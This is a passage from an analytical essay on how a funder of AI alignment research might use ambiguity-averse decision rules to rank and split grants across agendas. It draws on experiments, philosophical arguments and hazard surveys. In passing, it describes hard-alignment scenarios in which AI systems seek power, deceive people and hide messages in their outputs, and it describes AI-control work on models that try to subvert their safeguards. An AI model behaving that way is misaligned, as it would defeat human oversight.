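Berger and Bosetti also tested whether people avoid ambiguity because they are bad at combining probabilities. For another urn, a coin toss decided whether all the balls were red or all were black, giving each colour a 50% chance. Of the 58 policymakers who were not neutral about ambiguity, 24 correctly treated this urn as equivalent to the known one. Those 24 policymakers' attitude to ambiguity probably didn't come from a mistake in arithmetic, which removes one reason to ignore it. But these choices show only whether a person's α is above or below one half, and in the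 difference framing the funder needs to distinguish an α of 0.6 from one of 0.95.

### Could any of this justify a funder's α?

Even the 10% bets in these experiments are at least 25 times as likely to pay off as the funder's grant, which, with her ranges, has a probability between 0.00002 and 0.004 of averting a catastrophe. In *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes*, Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018) complained that researchers had virtually ignored very unlikely events. They note that earlier studies of unlikely events covered likelihoods of 10% to 30%, and that in one of them, people who experienced such events instead of reading a description found the ambiguous ones less attractive. A funder, by contrast, has usually only read about alignment agendas that might succeed.

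Some of what the experiments measure may not be a preference. Baillon and colleagues (2012) distinguish dislike of ambiguity, which is motivational, from insensitivity, a failure to discriminate between levels of likelihood that makes people treat too many things as roughly fifty-fifty. Insensitivity makes unlikely events seem more probable than they are. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* confirms that insensitivity is common outside the student populations usually studied in laboratories, and links it to lower rates of share and business ownership. If the funder likes long shots because one in a thousand and one in a hundred feel much the same to her, she should correct that error rather than build it into a lower α.

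There is little evidence that these attitudes predict what people do when real projects are at stake. *Ambiguity attitudes* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) reviewed the experiments and found mixed results on the link with behaviour outside the laboratory. *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments* (Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues) describes an experiment fairly close to the funder's problem, in which 1,500 people, representative of the Spanish population, played a game where a group succeeds only if its members contribute enough in total. In the paper's model, people who follow Γ-maximin contribute more when the chance of success and the effort required are ambiguous, but on average ambiguity had no effect on what the participants gave.

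Better measurements would still only describe people's attitudes. A person's caution about her own €20 is no obvious guide to how much weight she should give the worst case when the outcome affects everyone. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how that choice can bear on fairness. A planner has enough resources to make two of three buildings safe from an earthquake, or to give each of the three a two-thirds chance of surviving. One building collapses on average under either plan. Exactly one will fall if she protects two, but if she spreads the resources equally, nobody knows whether the buildings would tend to fall together. Using α-maxmin, Blanchet and colleagues find that avoiding this uncertainty goes with aversion to ambiguity or risk, and that sharing protection equally goes with the opposite attitude. A planner who took her α from a betting experiment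 would therefore be taking a position on fairness to the people in the third building, based on data that didn't measure anyone's views on fairness.

The funder might still treat an α slightly above one half as a reasonable default, since many people's choices seem to fit it. Such an α favors funding by a comfortable margin in the difference framing, but in the world framing it is almost exactly at the threshold. At α = 0.52 the agenda wins by 0.004 units, and if the sure alternative were worth 0.31 instead of 0.3, she would need an α above 0.55 to make the grant.

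## How do the rules rank several agendas against one another?

A funder of alignment research usually has several agendas to choose from, and some may help only in certain circumstances. Suppose a theoretical long shot would help if alignment turns out to be hard, while an incremental agenda, which improves methods developers already use, would help more if alignment turns out to be easy. Γ-maximin ranks the long shot first in the world framing and last in the difference framing.

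The figures are again illustrative. The hazard is 0.40 if alignment is hard and 0.02 if it is easy. The long shot has an efficacy of 0.002 if alignment is hard and 0 if it is easy. For the incremental agenda, the figures are 0.0005 and 0.02. The expected gains and the values of the resulting worlds are then:

| | Gain if hard | Gain if easy | World if hard | World if easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fund | 0 | 0 | −400 | −20 |
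| Sure alternative | 0.3 | 0.3 | −399.7 | −19.7 |
| Long shot | 0.8 | 0 | −399.2 | −20 |
| Incremental agenda | 0.2 | 0.4 | −399.8 | −19.6 |

The incremental agenda is 40 times as effective if alignment is easy, but its gain only doubles, because there is much less danger to remove.

Let *h* be the probability that alignment is hard. The funder's credal set contains every mixture of the two hypotheses, so *h* can be anything from 0 to 1. An agenda's expected value is linear in *h*, so its lowest and highest values occur at *h* = 0 and *h* = 1, and the table lists both.

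In the world framing, every option does worst if alignment is hard, so a Γ-maximin funder ranks the long shot first (−399.2), the sure alternative second (−399.7) and the incremental agenda third (−399.8). In the difference framing, she compares the options' lowest gains and ranks the sure alternative first (0.3), the incremental agenda second (0.2) and the long shot last (0), tied with leaving the money unspent.

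Only the long shot's standing changes between the two framings. The incremental agenda gains least if alignment is hard, which is also when the world is worst, so it doesn't hedge against that case and scores 0.2 higher than doing nothing in both framings.

The ranking in the difference framing is odd, because for someone with a single probability *h*, at least one of the agendas is always better than the sure alternative. The long shot gains 0.8*h* on average, which is more than the sure alternative's 0.3 when *h* is above 0.375. The incremental agenda gains 0.4 − 0.2*h*, which is more than 0.3 when *h* is below 0.5. The pessimist can rank both agendas below the sure alternative only because she judges the long shot as if alignment were certainly easy and the incremental agenda as if it were certainly hard. In the world framing, she judges all the options as if alignment were hard.

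She doesn't have to be completely ignorant about *h* to get these results. In the world framing, she puts the long shot first whenever the highest *h* she considers reasonable is above 0.4. In the difference framing, she puts the sure alternative first unless she can rule out every *h* up to 0.375 or every *h* from 0.5 upwards.

### The order at other values of α

If the funder also gives weight to the best case, the incremental agenda's lead over doing nothing is 0.4 − 0.2α in both framings. The long shot's lead is 0.8α in the world framing and 0.8(1 − α) in the difference framing. Comparing these with each other and with 0.3 gives the following orders, with ties at the boundaries:

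| α | World framing | Difference framing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | Incremental, sure, long shot | Long shot, incremental, sure |
| 0.375 to 0.4 | Incremental, long shot, sure | Long shot, incremental, sure |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Long shot, incremental, sure | Long shot, incremental, sure |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | Long shot, sure, incremental | Long shot, sure, incremental |
| 0.625 to 0.67 | Long shot, sure, incremental | Sure, long shot, incremental |
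| Above 0.67 | Long shot, sure, incremental | Sure, incremental, long shot |

When α is between 0.4 and 0.625, the two framings give the same order, with the long shot first. This range includes the values just above one half that Dembo and colleagues fitted to most of their subjects. A funder with moderate views about ambiguity could therefore ignore the framing here, although different payoffs would move the boundaries.

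In the world framing, a funder with a given α ranks the options as if she believed *h* equaled α. An optimist picks the incremental agenda because she acts as if alignment will probably be easy, and a pessimist picks the long shot because she acts as if it will probably be hard. In the difference framing, the value of *h* the funder acts on depends on which agenda she is scoring. At α = 0.2, she treats *h* as 0.8 for the long shot and 0.2 for the incremental agenda.

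### Splitting the grant

Now suppose the funder can divide the money, and that each agenda's gain is proportional to what it receives. If she gives 20% to the long shot and 80% to the incremental agenda, the expected gains are

$$\text{hard: } 0.2(0.8) + 0.8(0.2) = 0.32, \qquad \text{easy: } 0.2(0) + 0.8(0.4) = 0.32.$$

In the difference framing, a Γ-maximin funder prefers this split to the sure alternative because it gains 0.32 whichever hypothesis is true. Among grants to a single agenda, she would rank the long shot last, but her best grant includes some of it. As *h* goes from 0 to 1, the long shot's gain rises by 0.8 and the incremental agenda's falls by 0.2, so giving the long shot one part of the money for every four given to the incremental agenda cancels the ambiguity. Any split that gives the long shot between about 17% and 25% of the money beats the sure alternative.

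Once she can split the grant, she never chooses the sure alternative in the difference framing. She chooses the 20–80 split if α is above 0.6 and gives the whole grant to the long shot if α is below 0.6.

In the world framing, the pessimist puts everything on the long shot. The split leaves her with −399.68 if alignment is hard, and moving more money to the long shot raises that figure, up to −399.2. A less pessimistic funder doesn't split the grant either. She gives all of it to the long shot if α is above 0.4 and to the incremental agenda if α is below 0.4.

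The assumption of proportional gains is doubtful for theoretical research, since a fifth of a grant may not pay for even one researcher. If a part-funded long shot achieved less than three quarters of its proportional gain, no split would beat the sure alternative in the worst case. Diminishing returns would instead favour splitting, and Buchak notes that they can give even someone who maximises expected utility a reason to divide her money.

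### Why the split works

Buchak shows that ambiguity aversion favours diversifying only when the probabilities constrain one another, meaning that no single probability function gives every option its lowest expected value.

If a donor's two charities have chances of doing more good that sum to 1, giving $100 to each has an expected gain of exactly 3 units, while giving $200 to either one has a lowest expected gain of 2.5. But if both chances could be at their lowest at once, dividing the gift also has a lowest expected gain of 2.5, so it does not raise the minimum.

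In the general argument, an option's score is M − (2α − 1)S, where M is the midpoint of its expected values and S is half their spread. Buchak assumes that the midpoint of an even split is the average of the two midpoints. If the probabilities don't constrain one another, the split's S is also the average of the two, so its score is the average of the two scores and cannot be higher than both. If they do, the split's S is smaller than that average, and a donor with α above one half may prefer the split even if one of the charities is slightly better on its own.

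The two agendas satisfy Buchak's condition because both gains depend on *h*. If the long shot instead gained anywhere from 0 to 0.8 and the incremental agenda anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, for unrelated reasons, the 20–80 split could gain as little as 0.16. That is less than the 0.2 the incremental agenda guarantees on its own, so the difference-framed pessimist would go back to the sure alternative. Buchak suggests that probabilities may constrain one another when two charities look best according to opposing scientific models. Disagreement about the difficulty of alignment seems a good example.

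Risk aversion is a separate reason to diversify when projects succeed in different circumstances. Buchak mentions research on Alzheimer's disease, where each programme's success depends on what causes the disease. If the programmes are equally likely to succeed, a risk-averse donor prefers to fund several of them unless they would all succeed or fail together.

Buchak's result about ambiguity assumes an unambiguous status quo, as in the difference framing. In the world framing, the pessimist has a reason to give everything to the long shot, because it offsets ambiguity already in the world. Her two hypotheses are 380 units apart before she spends anything. The long shot narrows this gap by 0.8 units, while the incremental agenda widens it by 0.2.

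She would have a reason to diversify only if she could spend enough to make the hard case as good as the easy one. At the long shot's rate of return, that would take 475 grants of this size, and the research would have to avert 95% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen if alignment is hard. Even if returns stayed constant, no single funder is likely to come close to spending that much.

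### Agendas for hard and easy alignment

The example assumes that theoretical work is useful mainly if alignment is hard. Arb Research's 2025 annual review of technical AI safety offers some support for this. It gives most agendas a "target case", a guess at how hard alignment would be in the situations the agenda is meant for. In the worst case, AI systems commonly seek power, deceive people without having practised, and hide messages in their outputs. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers, and deception is hard for it to learn.

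Arb assigns the worst case to agent foundations, which tries to make ideas such as agency and optimisation mathematically precise. It also assigns the worst case to Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, the Alignment Research Center's work on heuristic arguments, and guaranteed-safe AI, a family of approaches that includes Britain's Safeguarded AI programme.

Arb's review labels several agendas closer to current practice "average", apparently in place of "optimistic". These include written specifications of how a model should behave, the use of weaker models to supervise stronger ones, and iterative alignment, in which developers adjust a model by rewarding better outputs. According to Arb, the case for iterative alignment assumes, among other things, that dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment and that models will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt. Arb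 estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment full-time, and gives a range of 10 to 100 for *Guaranteed-Safe AI*.

These labels are rough. Arb's reviewers call them their best guess, and say they are not specialists in most of the agendas and spent about two hours on each entry. The agent-foundations researcher Alex Altair commented on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* that his work was "definitely not worst-case, more like pessimistic-case". A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* reported that the entry on the consultancy AE Studio listed three outputs under titles that seemed invented.

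Arb also assigns the worst case to AI control, which develops ways to get useful work from models that may be trying to subvert their safeguards. Control is mostly practical engineering, so a funder who worries that alignment is hard does not have to choose a theoretical agenda that is unlikely to succeed.

### What advocates and critics claim

Some advocates make a stronger claim than the example does. *Wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem* argues that overseeing an AI system closely may stop parts of it from seizing control without ensuring that the system as a whole has the right aims. On this view, nobody can have good reason to expect the right aims without solving agent foundations or understanding minds well in some other way. Someone convinced of this would put *h* close to 1 and rank the long shot first in both framings, because little ambiguity would remain for either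 rule to penalise.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes formal guarantees as meant for AI systems that people can no longer safely interact with directly, because the systems might model and exploit human psychology. A critic replies that the approach will fail to handle exactly this problem, and asks how anyone could write a safety specification that rules out such exploitation. If the critic is right, an agenda aimed at hard alignment may have no efficacy when alignment is hard. A pessimist who found that view reasonable would refuse to fund the agenda even in the world framing.

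The assumption that the long shot has no efficacy if alignment is easy also needs a defence, because a theory good enough for the hard case might well work in the easy one, and theoretical results could improve practical methods. Relaxing the assumption makes little difference to the pessimist, however. If the long shot's efficacy were 0.002 in both cases, its gain in the easy case would be only 0.04, and the order in the difference framing would stay the same. It would need an efficacy of 0.015 in the easy case to match the sure alternative, more than seven times its efficacy if alignment is hard.

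*Core views on AI safety* (2023), published by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, supports the other half of the example. It describes scenarios ranging from ones where existing methods are nearly sufficient to ones where alignment is essentially unsolvable. In "medium-easy" scenarios, the company expected to make a lot of progress by refining techniques such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model with AI feedback based on written principles. In "medium-hard" scenarios, its best bet was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithms a neural network has learned. Anthropic therefore favoured a portfolio of research.

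Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, makes a similar distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial, through building the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to solving P versus NP, an open problem in mathematics. If developers only need to train away bad behaviour that they can detect, he thinks alignment is no harder than the steam engine, and he expects them to succeed. But he thinks there is little evidence against alignment being as hard as Apollo.

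The two hypotheses are hard to tell apart by looking at current models. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple, a leading proponent of guaranteed-safe AI, says these models are more aligned than he anticipated. But Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher, says in the same article that developers are still working "on easy mode" because their models are not yet really superhuman. Good results from incremental methods are therefore weaker evidence that alignment is easy than they seem.

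### Changes that upset the ranking

Hubinger's confidence about the easier cases fits the example's low hazard of 0.02. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues instead that humanity would probably die even in those cases unless governments and developers take the risk of extinction more seriously. If the hazard in the easy case were 0.30 and efficacy stayed the same, the incremental agenda would gain 6 units there. A world-framed funder would then prefer the long shot only if α were above about 0.91, rather than above 0.4.

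In the difference framing, the pessimist's best split would now give 88% to the *long shot*, because the incremental agenda would do so much good in the easy case that a small share of the money would cover that case. However, if the remaining danger came from carelessness rather than technical difficulty, better methods might avert less of it.

Incremental work could also do harm if alignment is hard. Anthropic thinks that much safety research requires large models, and acknowledges that such research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. If the incremental agenda's efficacy were −0.0005 in the hard case, it would lose 0.2 units there. The best split would then give about 43% to the long shot and gain only 0.23 units under either hypothesis, so the difference-framed pessimist would return to the sure alternative. The world-framed pessimist would still give everything to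 the long shot.

Anthropic's most pessimistic scenario is a greater problem for the world framing. In that scenario, alignment is essentially unsolvable and safety research is unlikely to reduce the risk much. Suppose the funder adds it as a third hypothesis, with a hazard of 0.90 and no efficacy for either agenda. The worst case is now −900 for both agendas and −899.7 for the sure alternative, so under Γ-maximin she chooses the sure alternative in both framings. Splitting the grant doesn't help, because neither agenda has any effect under this hypothesis.

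In the world framing, the long shot scores the same as leaving the money unspent at every value of α. Its worst case is that alignment is unsolvable and its best case is that alignment is easy, and it gains nothing in either. It is still the best option if alignment is hard but solvable, but α-maxmin gives no weight to intermediate scenarios like this one, where Anthropic thinks safety research is likely to matter most.

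Some research could still be useful in the unsolvable case. Anthropic said its role in that case would be to gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe, so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from building dangerous systems. If a grant for that purpose had an efficacy of 0.001, it would gain 0.9 units at a hazard of 0.90. The world-framed pessimist would then fund it ahead of both alignment agendas and the sure alternative.

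## Should a funder judge the difference made or the state of the world?

If a funder only wants the world to be better, she has reason to score the resulting world rather than her own improvement to it. Greaves and colleagues defend this view. They call a person purely benevolent if she prefers one option to another exactly when the first is better. Someone who wants to make a difference also cares that the improvement comes from her, which can lead her to choose differently.

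In one of their examples, Jon can help after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, his help saves 6 people and 14 still die. If it is mild, his help saves 2 and 1 still dies. If Jon cares only about the difference he makes, he should hope for the severe landslide. But a patient would not hope for a disease that takes 14 years off his life instead of one that takes off a single year, just because treatment for the worse disease wins back more years.

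Jon's hope does no harm because he can't choose the landslide, but a similar attitude affects what the funder does when the hazard is ambiguous. In the difference framing, a Γ-maximin funder guards against the safest world her advisers consider possible, where the hazard is 0.02, because her grant achieves least there.

In another of their examples, either of two parties might win an election. Before the vote, Catalina can build a relationship with one party or both, and a closer relationship with the winner will let her do more good. If she dislikes ambiguity about her own influence, she should get to know both parties, but if she dislikes ambiguity about how the country fares, she should concentrate on the one that would govern worse. The world-framed pessimist likewise gave her whole grant to the long shot, which helps only if alignment is hard.

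### Two cautious bettors

The main objection to being averse to ambiguity about the difference one makes uses an example with two people and Ellsberg's urns. Someone will draw one ball from each urn. Bussaba bets on black and Rochana bets on red, and each chooses which urn to bet on. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn does as much good as saving 10 + *x* lives.

A bet on the known urn saves 5 lives on average. If the probability of either colour in the unknown urn ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and *x* is 0.5, a bet on that urn scores

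$$10.5\,[0.4\alpha + 0.6(1-\alpha)] = 6.3 - 2.1\alpha,$$

which is below 5 when α is above about 0.62. Two people that averse to ambiguity both choose the known urn. Exactly one of them wins, which saves 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would still have won, and they would have done as much good as saving 10.5 lives, whatever the urn held. Under Γ-maximin, they would make the same mistake for any *x* below 2.5.

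Talking to each other would not help, because each prefers the known urn whatever the other does. Greaves and colleagues call this strong collective defeat: people have the same beliefs, but every combination of choices that none of them would change on her own is worse than some other combination, meaning no better in any state and worse in at least one. They prove that this cannot happen to people who maximise the expected value of the same good. Such people agree on the score of each combination, so nobody has a reason to move away from the highest-scoring one. The proof also works for people who use α-maxmin in the world framing, provided they share a credal set and an α.

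Even in the world framing, Bussaba and Rochana may need to talk to each other. Under Γ-maximin, they score 10.5 if both choose the unknown urn, 10 if both choose the known urn, and only 9.2 if they choose different urns. If each expects the other to choose the known urn, both will choose it. A phone call would let them agree on the unknown urn instead.

### Two funders with rival agendas

Something similar could happen in alignment research. Suppose two funders have one grant each, and each has the expertise to support only one agenda. One agenda works only if advanced AI resembles today's neural networks, and the other works only if it doesn't. Suppose also that the hazard is 0.40 either way, and that an agenda has an efficacy of 0.002 if its hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Funding the agenda with the true hypothesis therefore gains 0.8 units, and funding the other gains nothing.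 Both funders put the probability that AI will resemble today's networks anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.

If each funder uses Γ-maximin to score only the improvement she makes herself, both choose the sure alternative, because each agenda gains only 0.24 in its worst case. Together they gain 0.6, but they would have gained 0.8 under either hypothesis if both had made their grants. Under α-maxmin, they make the same mistake whenever α is above about 0.81.

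This loss is less stark than the one with the urns, because the two grants reduce the probability of catastrophe by 0.0008 and so will most likely change nothing, while the sure alternatives would have done some good. But both funders would give up that sure good for the 0.0008 reduction if they knew which hypothesis was true and one of them held the right grant, and one of them is certain to hold it whichever hypothesis is true.

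In the world framing, each funder's choice depends on the other's. If one has funded her agenda, the other makes the second grant, because it leaves a world worth −399.2 for certain, while the sure alternative leaves one worth −399.46 in the worst case. If one has chosen the sure alternative, the other does too. Funders who use this framing therefore need to share their plans. In the difference framing, sharing plans wouldn't change their choices.

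A single funder who controlled both grants would fund both agendas under either framing. But if she made the grants in successive years and judged each by the difference it made on its own, she would reject both. She could avoid this by judging her grants together, and two funders could agree to judge the combined difference their grants make. Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should then include only those two funders rather than everyone who affects the outcome. If it includes everyone, the funders are judging something close to the state of the world.

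### An objection that applies only to risk

Greaves and colleagues use a coin toss to raise another objection to scoring the difference one makes. The table gives the value of the world under each option.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + *x* |

A gives an even chance of 10 or 20, and B gives an even chance of 10 or slightly more than 20. B is better for the world because it "stochastically dominates" A: it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some. But A improves on doing nothing by 10 either way, while B improves on it by 0 or by 20 + *x*. Someone averse to risk in her own difference chooses A when *x* is small. If she values a difference at its square root, she does so for any *x* below 20. (A footnote in the working paper says 2.5, which seems to be a slip.)

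This objection does not apply to the funder's rules. The coin has known odds, so both rules compare an expected improvement of 10 with one of 10 + *x*/2 and favour B. More generally, if one option stochastically dominates another under every probability function in the credal set, it also has the higher expected improvement under each, so its lowest and highest scores are both higher. Greaves and colleagues accept this. The abstract of their final version (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024) mentions only risk aversion, so a reader could easily think that the whole case also applies to ambiguity.

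The case against difference-making ambiguity aversion therefore rests on collective defeat, and they admit that this argument isn't conclusive. Someone could insist that benevolent people may sometimes frustrate one another. Two people who score the whole world can also end up with a result both consider worse if only one of them is averse to risk, or, under ambiguity, if they have different values of α. Still, it is stranger for funders to frustrate each other when they share the same beliefs, α and aims than when their attitudes differ.

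### Meaning, accountability and ignorance

Some people may want their work to be meaningful as well as beneficial. A donor who saves hundreds of children from malaria has done something significant with her life. If she supports work against extinction that turns out to make no difference, she may feel that her sacrifice was for nothing. Greaves and colleagues think this desire for meaning explains much of the appeal of difference-making, but doubt that it justifies difference-making. If the donor hoped to find meaning by being benevolent, she should find more of it in choosing what is better. This reply is weaker against a donor who openly wants both meaning and benefit and is spending her own money.

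Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that people choosing for others should maximise expected welfare and not be averse to risk. If they should also not be averse to ambiguity, a foundation has no good reason to use Γ-maximin under either framing.

Accountability looks like a better reason for a foundation to focus on the difference it makes. Its trustees can ask what a grant achieved, but they can't reasonably hold a programme officer responsible for the state of the world. But they will probably never learn whether an alignment grant averted a catastrophe. They can check whether the researchers proved their theorems, published their failures and spent the money as agreed, and these checks are compatible with either framing.

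A funder may also say that she has some idea of what her grant would add, but none of what the whole world is worth. The think tank Rethink Priorities set the background value of the world at zero in one of its models, partly because finding the true figure seemed intractable. Neither Γ-maximin nor α-maxmin requires the full figure. If uncertainty about pandemics, for example, is unrelated to the hazard and to the research, it adds the same amount to every option's score and can be ignored.

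She does need to know whatever varies with the hazard. Suppose the advisers who put the hazard at 0.40 expect AI to advance quickly, and so expect 500 units of benefit from new medicines and greater wealth, while those who put it at 0.02 expect none. Without a grant, the world is then worth 100 at the high hazard and −20 at the low one, so the low hazard is now the worst case. There, the world is worth −19.98 if she funds the agenda and −19.7 if she funds the sure alternative, so a pessimist using the world framing won't fund the agenda. Any extra benefit above about 380 units has this effect. This is a serious practical problem for the world framing, since many people who fear advanced AI also expect large benefits from it.

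### What counts as doing nothing?

The difference framing has its own problem, because improvement has to be measured from some baseline. So far, the baseline has been leaving the money unspent, but if a foundation has a standing grant, doing nothing means the grant continues until someone cancels it. Greaves and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning, and note that if it doesn't, that is an objection to judging a grant by the difference it makes.

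The table gives each option's lowest expected improvement under the usual illustrative ranges of 0.02 to 0.40 for the hazard and 0.001 to 0.01 for the efficacy.

| Baseline | Do not fund | Sure alternative | Fund the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money unspent | 0 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Sure alternative | −0.3 | 0 | −0.28 |
| Agenda already funded | −4.0 | −3.7 | 0 |
| One of the three at random | −1.43 | −1.13 | −0.09 |

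If the money would otherwise be unspent or go to the sure alternative, a Γ-maximin funder refuses to fund the agenda. If she already funds it, the same evidence leads her to continue, because the worst case for cancelling is that she gives up research worth 4 units. The world framing needs no baseline, so her existing commitments make no difference.

*Better difference-making views*, an essay by a consequentialist with some sympathy for difference-making, objects to this bias towards the status quo and argues that the usual approach can discourage action altogether. Suppose there are two possible states of the world, and acting would lead to a tornado in one while not acting would lead to a tornado in the other. An outcome is worth 0 with a tornado and 1 without. If the probability of each state could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, acting could lower expected value by up to 0.2. A pessimist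 who scores the difference she makes therefore does nothing, although acting is no more likely than inaction to cause a tornado. If she scores the state of the world instead, the options tie, because each has a worst-case expected value of 0.4. Nearly every grant has unpredictable side effects, so scoring the difference she makes could count against almost anything she might do.

The essay suggests several remedies, mostly with risk aversion in mind. One is to measure the difference in both directions, scoring an option by its advantage over the default minus the default's advantage over it. Under α-maxmin, this removes the funder's attitude to ambiguity from the ranking. For any α, the score is the sum of the lowest and highest expected improvements, which ranks options exactly as α = 0.5 does. On this measure, the agenda scores 4.02 and the sure alternative 0.6.

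Another remedy is to use a random option as the baseline, as in the last row of the table, so that no option has a special status. The agenda then ranks first, but this result depends on how many options the funder lists. If she listed 13 equally good sure alternatives instead of one, she would choose one of them over the agenda. The essay accepts that, with this baseline, a choice between two options depends on what else is available, and treats that as a smaller problem than giving inaction a special status.

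She could also use each option as a baseline in turn and add up the scores. In the first three rows of the table, the agenda's scores total −0.26 and the sure alternative's total −3.4. The essay warns that methods like this may favour long shots even more than expected value does. Its most permissive proposal is to reject an option only if another does at least as well from every baseline and better from at least one. That rules out leaving the money unspent but allows either of the other two options. This is reasonable if no baseline is special, but it doesn't help her choose between those two.

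### How attitudes to risk change priorities

Laura Duffy's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023) compares several causes under different attitudes to risk. It is part of a Rethink Priorities series, introduced in *Causes and uncertainty*, on whether donors should maximise expected value and whether doing so means putting existential risk first.

Duffy distinguishes between wanting to avoid the worst states of the world, wanting to avoid making no difference or doing harm, and being cautious when probabilities are unclear. To model aversion to the worst states, she applies Buchak's theory of risk aversion to eight possible worlds, which differ in whether hens or shrimp are suffering and whether an existential catastrophe occurs. She models aversion to making no difference in two ways, giving extra weight either to lower-ranked results or to results that do more harm.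 In a further model, she gives credit for reducing the probability of a catastrophe and applies ambiguity aversion to the estimated reduction.

She considers two existential-risk projects: a risky one with a higher expected value that might backfire, and a conservative one that is more likely to help. The table gives their scores when their effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years, along with scores for two other causes. A score of 3 means a risk-adjusted benefit of at least 1,000 units per $1,000 spent, and each further point means ten times as much. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units can differ between models, so the scores are best compared within a column.

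| | Expected value | Averse to making no difference | Averse to ambiguity about expected difference | Averse to the worst states | Averse to the worst states and ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative existential-risk project | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

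These results assume moderate risk aversion and the higher of two levels of ambiguity aversion. At the lower level, the risky project still scores 3 in the middle column. If the effects last only 100 to 1,000 years, the project's expected-value score falls to 3, the same as for cage-free campaigns.

Mild aversion to making no difference makes the risky existential-risk projects worse than doing nothing, and moderate aversion rules out the conservative ones too. Someone who maximises expected value would give up saving 10 people for certain for slightly more than a 1% chance of saving 1,000. In one of Duffy's models, a donor who needs at least a 3% chance to make that trade would not support any of these projects. But this is aversion to risk, whereas in the difference framing the funder gives a grant credit for reducing the probability of catastrophe, even if no catastrophe was coming.

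Even in the model based on expected difference, ambiguity aversion makes the risky project worse than doing nothing but leaves the conservative one with a high score. This suggests that the possibility of harm matters most. In the funder's model too, an agenda whose efficacy might be negative came last in both framings.

The last column does not show which framing is better. Its calculation starts from the state of the world, but its scores measure improvements on doing nothing, so it seems to apply ambiguity aversion to those improvements rather than to the world's total value. A hedge against an ambiguous hazard would then get no credit. Rethink Priorities also stresses that many inputs are guesses and that its models ignore diminishing returns, so the figures are more useful for comparing attitudes than for choosing a charity.

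### Can a funder justify anything by naming a catastrophe?

In the world framing, a funder using Γ-maximin can't justify a project just by describing a terrible outcome it could prevent, because the project must still satisfy the condition p_hi s_lo L > b. Describing a catastrophe that the project doesn't affect adds the same loss to every option, so it doesn't favor the project. As before, a project that might be worthless fails the condition however bad the catastrophe is.

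The condition protects less well against exaggerated probabilities. Suppose a lobbyist warns of an obscure catastrophe that would also destroy 1,000 units, and offers a project that would avert at least a tenth of such catastrophes. If the catastrophe's highest reasonable probability is 0.001, the project gains 0.1 units and the funder refuses. If he persuades her that 0.01 is reasonable, it gains 1.0 and she agrees, although he has not shown that the catastrophe is likely. In the difference framing, she would still refuse if the lowest reasonable probability were close to zero, but that framing would also let one credible adviser who sees no danger block a grant against any catastrophe.

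The funder also has to count the harm a project might do. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, warn that existing approaches to studying existential risk may increase harm, and want researchers to account for the dangers of exceptional actions taken to prevent catastrophe. Suppose a proposal to give one agency emergency control over AI research would avert at least 1% of catastrophes. At a hazard of 0.40, it would gain at least 4 units. If abuses of that power could do as much as 5 units of harm, the proposal fails under Γ-maximin. The rule protects the funder only if someone estimates that harm, which people in a hurry to prevent a disaster may neglect to do.

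People can also dispute the size of the loss, because L depends on how much they think the future is worth. Cremer and Kemp list accommodating different values among the field's challenges. An opponent can name a worse catastrophe, such as the long and miserable future in Pettigrew's argument.

A larger L can justify moving money from malaria nets to AI safety, but not choosing one alignment agenda over another. If two agendas address the same catastrophe at the same cost, and their efficacies do not depend on the hazard, p_hi and L are the same for both. A world-framed Γ-maximin funder should then choose the agenda with the higher s_lo, regardless of how severe either applicant says the catastrophe would be.

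## What ranges of probability does the evidence support?

Recent surveys give a funder some basis for choosing a range of hazard probabilities. But her decision depends mostly on how effective a particular alignment agenda would be, and there are almost no published figures for that.

### Estimates of the hazard

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean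 was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

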